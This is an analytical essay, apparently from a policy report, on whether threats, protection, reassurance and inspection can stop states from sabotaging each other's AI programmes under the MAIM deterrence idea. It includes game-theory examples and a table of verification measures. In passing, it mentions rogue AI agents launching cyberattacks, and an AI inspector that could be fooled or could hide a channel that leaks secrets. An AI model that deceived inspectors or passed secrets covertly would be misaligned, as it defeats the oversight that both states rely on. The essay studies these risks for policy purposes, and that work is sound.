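For technologies in the dead zone, one suggestion is to limit what states do instead of what they possess. A ban on attacking data centres, for example, would not require anyone to inspect a model. But states could respond only after the damage was done, and if it looked like an ordinary breakdown, they might not know that anyone had broken the rule.

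## Can threats, protection or reassurance prevent attacks on AI programmes?

Suppose Y leads in AI and wants to stop X from attacking its programme. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, sets out three strategies. Y can protect its programme so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish X for attacking, or make peace attractive enough that X prefers it. Each strategy changes a different part of X's comparison between the likely results of attacking and those of holding back.

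MAIM also relies on threats, but in this case X threatens to sabotage Y's programme if Y tries to dominate, hoping to deter Y from trying. MAIM therefore works only while Y's programme stays exposed to sabotage, whereas a threat of retaliation is meant to keep that programme safe.

### How MAIM is meant to work

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could overpower even nuclear-armed rivals, and that a state that lost control of one could endanger everyone. They infer that rivals would rather attack than accept either outcome. They also think an attack would work, because leading projects depend on large, exposed data centres. A government has little reason to seek dominance if it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

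Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Governments could prepare to attack without accepting any theory of superintelligence, because spies and military hackers are already employed to watch a rival's technology and plan to disrupt it.

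The threats escalate in steps. X begins with espionage to find out what Y is doing. It could then secretly spoil a training run through an insider or malware and, if that failed, openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes are among the most severe steps, along with threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step is meant to show Y that X is alarmed and willing to go further.

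Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to make this less dangerous. The states would discuss the steps of the ladder beforehand, so that neither would mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections so that X could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

Building data centres far from cities would save lives if X attacked, but it would make an attack easier to justify. Mueller mentions the opposite policy of placing likely targets near civilians so that an attack looks more likely to escalate. If moving a data centre out of a city cut the expected deaths from a strike from 1,000 to 10, fewer people would die on average unless strikes became at least 100 times as likely. Remote sites therefore seem better for limiting deaths at the data centre, though each extra strike would carry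 some risk of a wider war.

### Would the threat of sabotage stop a race?

In an early critique of MAIM, Mueller and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well carry on and hope the programme survives.

How far this is true depends on what X demands. In the earlier comparison with nuclear deterrence, Y would gain 100 by dominating X and would lose a cluster worth 20 if sabotage worked. If q is the chance that sabotage works, racing is worth

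100(1 − q) − 20q = 100 − 120q

If X insists that Y give up AI altogether, Y gets nothing by complying, so it races unless q is above five-sixths. If X asks Y only to stop short of fully automated AI research, and Y's ordinary AI business is worth 40, Y does better by complying once q is above one-half. The narrower demand is much easier to enforce because Y keeps its ordinary business if it complies.

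Some critics argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, because the prize from superintelligence could be so large that racing is worth almost any risk. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 100, sabotage would need about a 94 per cent chance of success to hold Y to the narrow demand. If the prize were infinite, nothing could deter Y, not even a threat of nuclear war, but few governments think that way. A government that feared losing control of its own superintelligence would value the prize much less.

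A more practical problem is that an attack may only delay Y. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Y could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere, and that distributed methods may leave fewer sites worth attacking. If X had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, Y would still have about a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so X would have to keep attacking.

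Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs to hold only for some years, until states can build a system they can verify, and does not have to stop every race. Meanwhile the threat would push Y towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If Y ignored repeated warnings and hardened its sites, X would also have good evidence of Y's intentions.

The last of these claims is doubtful. Y might harden its sites only because X had threatened to attack them, so X would learn little about whether Y wanted to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American attempts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. But the strikes of June 2025 did not prevent another war, so Iran is not an encouraging precedent for a policy that has to work for years.

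### Red lines

AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because Y can approach superintelligence without doing anything that clearly calls for a response. Suppose X would lose 5 units from each of ten advances by Y, and 30 from a confrontation. X has no reason to confront Y over any single advance, but it would lose 50 from all ten.

MAIM's defenders propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems develop the next generation without human researchers. One defender wrote in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect it. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take longer according to most forecasts, and that states could agree on an earlier line if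 this one left too little time.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a severe cyberattack on its infrastructure, without defining "severe", and no cyberattack has brought down the American power grid. This is some evidence that vague threats can work, although rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Exact lines also have drawbacks, Mueller notes, because an opponent can safely go right up to them and leaders dislike rigid commitments. In the past decade, American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats.

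The proposed line is fairly clearly defined, but Arnold's argument about observability implies that X may be unable to tell when Y has crossed it. Even with internal data, METR could not agree with Anthropic about an earlier threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than METR did.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that this uncertainty would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right that the uncertainty comes from poor visibility, but MAIM would also have both states prepare attacks on each other's programmes, which shortens the time between an alarm and a strike. MAIM is likely to be safer than an unregulated race only if the threats are combined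 with the talks and inspections.

### Would anyone carry out these threats?

Y can make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines work. If the threat does work, it also deters the open cyberattacks on American data centres that MAIM relies on.

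Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Y's most advanced work might depend on far fewer sites, so X might not need to hit hundreds. In that case, Y could respond by spreading the work over more sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to sabotaging AI programmes to change. They say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that governments may regard sabotage as self-defence if they come to see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival. At present, however, training a model is a normal commercial activity, so a state that attacked a data centre to prevent it would look like the aggressor.

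Y's threats to retaliate have a different weakness. Mueller warns that a state losing the race might happily trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". In chess, a rook is usually valued at 5 and a queen at 9. On those values, if X wrecks Y's stronger programme and Y wrecks X's weaker one in return, X loses 5 and Y loses 9. If X cares only about how far behind it is, the exchange leaves it 4 better off. To deter X, Y would therefore have to threaten at least 4 more in damage, for example through sanctions or attacks on targets outside the AI industry.

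Threats of larger punishments are harder to believe, because carrying them out is also worse for the side that punishes. Mueller thinks that nuclear and conventional forces should deter a large attack on American or Chinese infrastructure, but that there must be some threshold below which X could attack with little fear of a nuclear reply. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. Y's threat is most believable when retaliating would be in Y's interest anyway. For example, if Y learned that X had used a trading company to smuggle malware into its data centres, Y would want to ban the company whether or not it had threatened to.

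Hendrycks and Khoja respond to this kind of objection by arguing that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because X attacks to stop Y's project rather than to punish Y. The chess comparison supports their view that a trailing state would be willing to sabotage the leader. But it also means the arrangement is less mutual than the name suggests, since the leader gets little protection from being able to sabotage the trailing state.

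### Root's games of sabotage

Root models the United States and China as players who can cooperate with or sabotage each other. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but both states choose sabotage. The invented scores below have the same structure, with X's score first in each cell.

| | Y cooperates | Y sabotages |
|---|---|---|
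| **X cooperates** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| **X sabotages** | 12, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each state does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other and end up with 5 each instead of 10. MAIM requires the fear of sabotage to produce restraint, but in this game it does not.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", decisive new weapons that AGI might make possible. If a successful saboteur could get one, raising its score from 12 to 20, the gain from betraying a cooperative rival would rise from 2 to 10.

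Playing the game repeatedly often makes cooperation easier, because each state can punish the other later. If one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, a state that sabotages under the original scores gains 2 at once and loses 5 in every later round. It should therefore cooperate if the chance of each further round is at least two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent. With wonder weapons, the chance must be at least two-thirds.

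Root, however, finds that repeated rounds make the rivalry worse, and so does the option of a pre-emptive strike. This may be because a state that gains a decisive weapon no longer has to worry about later rounds. If so, the closer states think they are to such a weapon, the less a threat of future punishment can restrain them.

Only the last version of Root's model, which adds the shared dangers mentioned earlier, could make cooperation possible. For example, a state that suffers sabotage might skip safety tests to catch up. Suppose sabotage by one state adds a danger that costs each of them 3, and sabotage by both costs each of them 4. With the original scores, the game becomes:

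| | Y cooperates | Y sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
| **X sabotages** | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither state now wants to break mutual cooperation, but neither wants to be the first to stop if both are sabotaging. X should cooperate as long as it thinks Y is less than 50% likely to sabotage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say they think the real competition over superintelligence has this form, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, racing to build it would greatly increase the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI.

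In a trust dilemma, evidence that one state is cooperating can be enough to make the other cooperate, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where the other would take advantage of it. Which game the states are in depends partly on what their leaders believe. A government that thinks the shared dangers are small has a reason to cheat, however well inspectors can show that the other is cooperating.

### Making an attack less useful

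Y can protect its programme by shooting down missiles, hiding or disguising its sites, strengthening them, or keeping enough spare capacity to recover. Mueller points out that such protection works whether or not X believes a promise about the future. A second power supply, for example, works whatever X thinks of Y's resolve. But Y has to pay for protection in advance, and the more Y values reaching AGI first, the less willing it will be to accept delays.

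As with the theft of weights, strong protection in one place does not make up for weakness in another. Mueller recommends exercises in which experts play the attacker, because the most important weaknesses may not be obvious. Private companies own most of the American AI industry and may resist costly precautions, so the government might have to pay for some of them.

Y could also try to destroy X's missiles or disrupt its hackers before they attacked. Mueller counts this as a form of protection, but it could start the war Y wanted to avoid.

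Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, develop the idea of protection into a strategy for the United States. They draw on measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, when a force that could "ride out" an attack did not have to launch at the first warning. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

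The second part could reduce America's own incentive to attack. In the earlier two-period example, X had a reason for preventive war when Y's later chance of winning was 0.9 but not when it was 0.6. If X could develop defences that lowered that chance to 0.6, it would no longer need to stop Y's research. The strategy would also be useful whether AGI arrived soon, late or never, which is an advantage when forecasts differ so much.

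Its success depends on being able to counter weapons that do not yet exist. X might also mistake some of Y's countermeasures, such as tools for disabling enemy drones by cyberattack, for preparations to attack.

Mazarr suggests a similar approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It combines resilience with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He thinks superintelligence will probably arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so no single moment will give one state complete dominance. If he is right, X can wait and adapt. But if progress suddenly accelerated, X would have much less time to build defences, and a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep.

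### Finding out who attacked

Retaliation can deter sabotage only if the victim is likely enough to identify the saboteur. Suppose X would gain 10 from sabotaging Y's data centres and lose 40 if Y retaliated. X would expect to gain by going ahead if the chance of retaliation were below 25 per cent. If better forensic work raised that chance from 20 to 30 per cent, X would do better to hold back, even though the data centres were no harder to attack.

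Mueller considers this ability clearly desirable, because it strengthens deterrence without threatening states that behave well. It could also prevent retaliation against the wrong country. In one exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, a simulated National Security Council had to advise the president after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker correctly proved essential for deciding how to deal with other countries.

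Technical evidence may show which computers an attacker used without showing who gave the order or why. It is also of little use if Y mistakes the sabotage for a routine failure and never investigates.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would work even if Y never identified the saboteur, because the risk of losing its project would deter it. But they also want the early steps on the ladder to serve as warnings. If Y thinks a faulty cooling pump ruined its training run, it has received no warning and will repair the pump and start again. X therefore has to choose between hiding its part in the sabotage and using the sabotage to warn Y.

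### Protection and reassurance can conflict

The main difficulty Mueller sees in combining threats, protection and reassurance is that Y cannot protect its AI programme as well as possible and also leave it vulnerable enough to reassure X, the potential attacker. For example, dispersing the programme greatly reduces the delay that a single strike can cause, but it also removes X's reassurance if X was counting on being able to stop Y.

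For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose burying or heavily fortifying the largest clusters. X might take such a project as proof that Y was preparing to dominate, which would give X a reason to attack before Y finished building. Mueller sees less danger in resilience, since most protective measures do not help Y attack anyone. The disagreement is partly about what X fears. Y's spare data centres are harmless if X fears only an ordinary attack, but if X fears superintelligence itself, anything that helps Y's programme survive may look threatening.

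Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States hardens its programme, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements. It would keep open the possibility of an American victory, but that possibility would give China more cause to attack early.

Y could protect its weights strictly while leaving its largest cluster above ground, where X could still hit it. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article counted theft of weights as arguably a kind of attack that MAIM could use, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But if Y leaves its weights exposed to X's spies, other thieves may be able to steal them too, whereas few criminal groups could destroy a large data centre with missiles.

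States would find it difficult to make their AI industries vulnerable on purpose. Mueller notes that the American industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies, so the government could not easily make it vulnerable even if voters accepted the idea. Each new site would also reduce X's leverage over Y, and the states would have to keep renegotiating how much vulnerability was enough.

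### Making peace more attractive

Desperate states sometimes attack despite very poor odds. Mueller cites Japan, which went to war in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse, and suggests that China's leaders might feel the same if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. Further threats may do little to deter X in such a case, because it already expects to lose badly if it does nothing.

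Y could offer X a share in the benefits of AI. In the first row of the two-period example, X could expect 1.3 from attacking and at most 1.1 from waiting. If Y offered technology that would be worth 0.25 to X in the later period, waiting could be worth up to 1.35. But if X thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Y will break its promise, the offer is worth only 0.125, and attacking is again better. X would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of receiving the technology for waiting to be the better choice.

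Mueller suggests making such benefits continuous but conditional on good behaviour. For example, Y might give X access to new medical models every few months, so that both would lose something if the arrangement broke down. Y would have to choose carefully what to share, because technology that makes X less hostile may also make it better at attacking. Even an AI project shared among American allies might reassure China a little, if China expected the allies to restrain Washington.

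A bad reputation would make reassurance harder. Mueller warns that foreign governments notice whatever fits their suspicions, and judge by actions more than words. If the United States promised to share its AI while racing for a monopoly, China would probably pay more attention to the race. A single gesture of restraint might not help much either.

One of the easier forms of reassurance is to avoid exaggerating what AGI could do. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage tended to support a more aggressive response. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military value, though he admits that a government's statements carry little weight compared with those of companies trying to attract investors.

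### Inspections and hardware guarantees

X needs evidence that Y is keeping an agreement, and Y has to provide it without revealing its secrets. Each measure in the table could verify something useful, but none would show X everything it wants to know.

| Measure | What it could verify | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and measuring power at declared sites | The most computing that Y could do there | Secret sites, better algorithms and the purpose of the work |
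| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where registered chips are | What they are doing, and any unregistered chips |
| AI inspection of code and records | Whether declared work follows an agreed rule | Undeclared work, or work that fools the inspecting AI |
| A joint off-switch | That registered chips stop when either state withdraws permission | Copies of the model on other chips |
| Regular sharing of models or research | That Y has shared what it promised so far | Better models that Y keeps back |
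| A promise not to attack | Nothing in advance | Secret preparations and sabotage that Y mistakes for a fault |
| Forensic evidence after an attack | Which systems the attacker used, and perhaps who it was | Motives, and attacks that nobody notices |

MAIM's defenders rely most on the red line against AI taking over research. Counting chips is the least intrusive check on Y's work, but it could not show whether Y had crossed that line inside a permitted cluster.

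Hendrycks and Khoja also propose checking the location of chips. A trusted computer could send a coded question that only a particular chip can answer, and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the computer. Y can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but not closer. Y could still cheat by extracting the chip's secret code and using it in another machine. The system would also not cover chips made before it existed.

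Inspecting an AI programme can expose its secrets, and AI inspectors might partly solve this problem. An AI could examine Y's code and training records inside Y's own data centre, then report to X only whether the work followed the rules. This would reveal less than a visit by foreign experts, who would remember what they saw. But both states would have to trust the AI. X would worry that Y had tampered with it, and Y would worry that it contained a hidden way to send secrets to X.

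An inspector can check a random sample of records instead of reading them all. If 1 per cent of Y's training records broke the rules, an AI that examined 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But if Y kept the forbidden work at a secret site, the inspector could examine every declared record and find nothing, so X would still need spies, satellite pictures and chip sales records to look for other sites.

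Hendrycks and colleagues also raise the possibility of joint off-switches. Registered chips might need regular permission from both governments, and would stop if either refused. In the earlier example of false alarms, X should act on a single alarm only if missing a real breakthrough would be more than 5.4 times as bad as acting needlessly. Suppose missing a breakthrough would do X 100 units of harm, a needless missile strike 60, and a needless one-week pause only 5. After a single alarm, X should hold off on a strike but use the switch and investigate.

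An off-switch would therefore let X respond to weak evidence without doing lasting damage. But X might use it too often, or use it during a war to stop services that Y's hospitals and banks needed. Y would have good reason to limit the switch to training clusters and to make it hard for hackers to reach. The switch would also have to take effect before Y copied a finished model to unregistered chips.

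So far these ideas are more proposals than working systems. Hendrycks and Khoja describe research on verification as early but promising, and expect states to invest in it only when they have a strong reason, which they think the threat of sabotage would provide. But that threat might also make Y less willing to let inspectors in, since what the inspectors learned could help X attack.

### Crisis channels

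In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for communication about AI. Mueller had recommended that the two countries discuss reducing AI risks and using AI in ways that would benefit both. He thought such talks could help, at least a little, to make peace more acceptable to each.

In a crisis, a communication channel could let one government explain an event before the other reacted to it. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese state network, for example, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. Beijing could use the channel to verify that the message came from the American government, but not that it was true, because Washington would say the same thing if it had ordered the attack.

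Evidence would make the message more useful. Suppose China at first thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the break-in was an accident. Suppose also that an innocent American government would have a 90 per cent chance of producing convincing computer records, and a guilty one a 30 per cent chance of forging them. If China received such records, its estimate would rise to 75 per cent, which may be enough for it to wait for more evidence. For the records to arrive in time, the two governments would need to agree beforehand on what to exchange, and companies would have to report incidents to their own government within hours.
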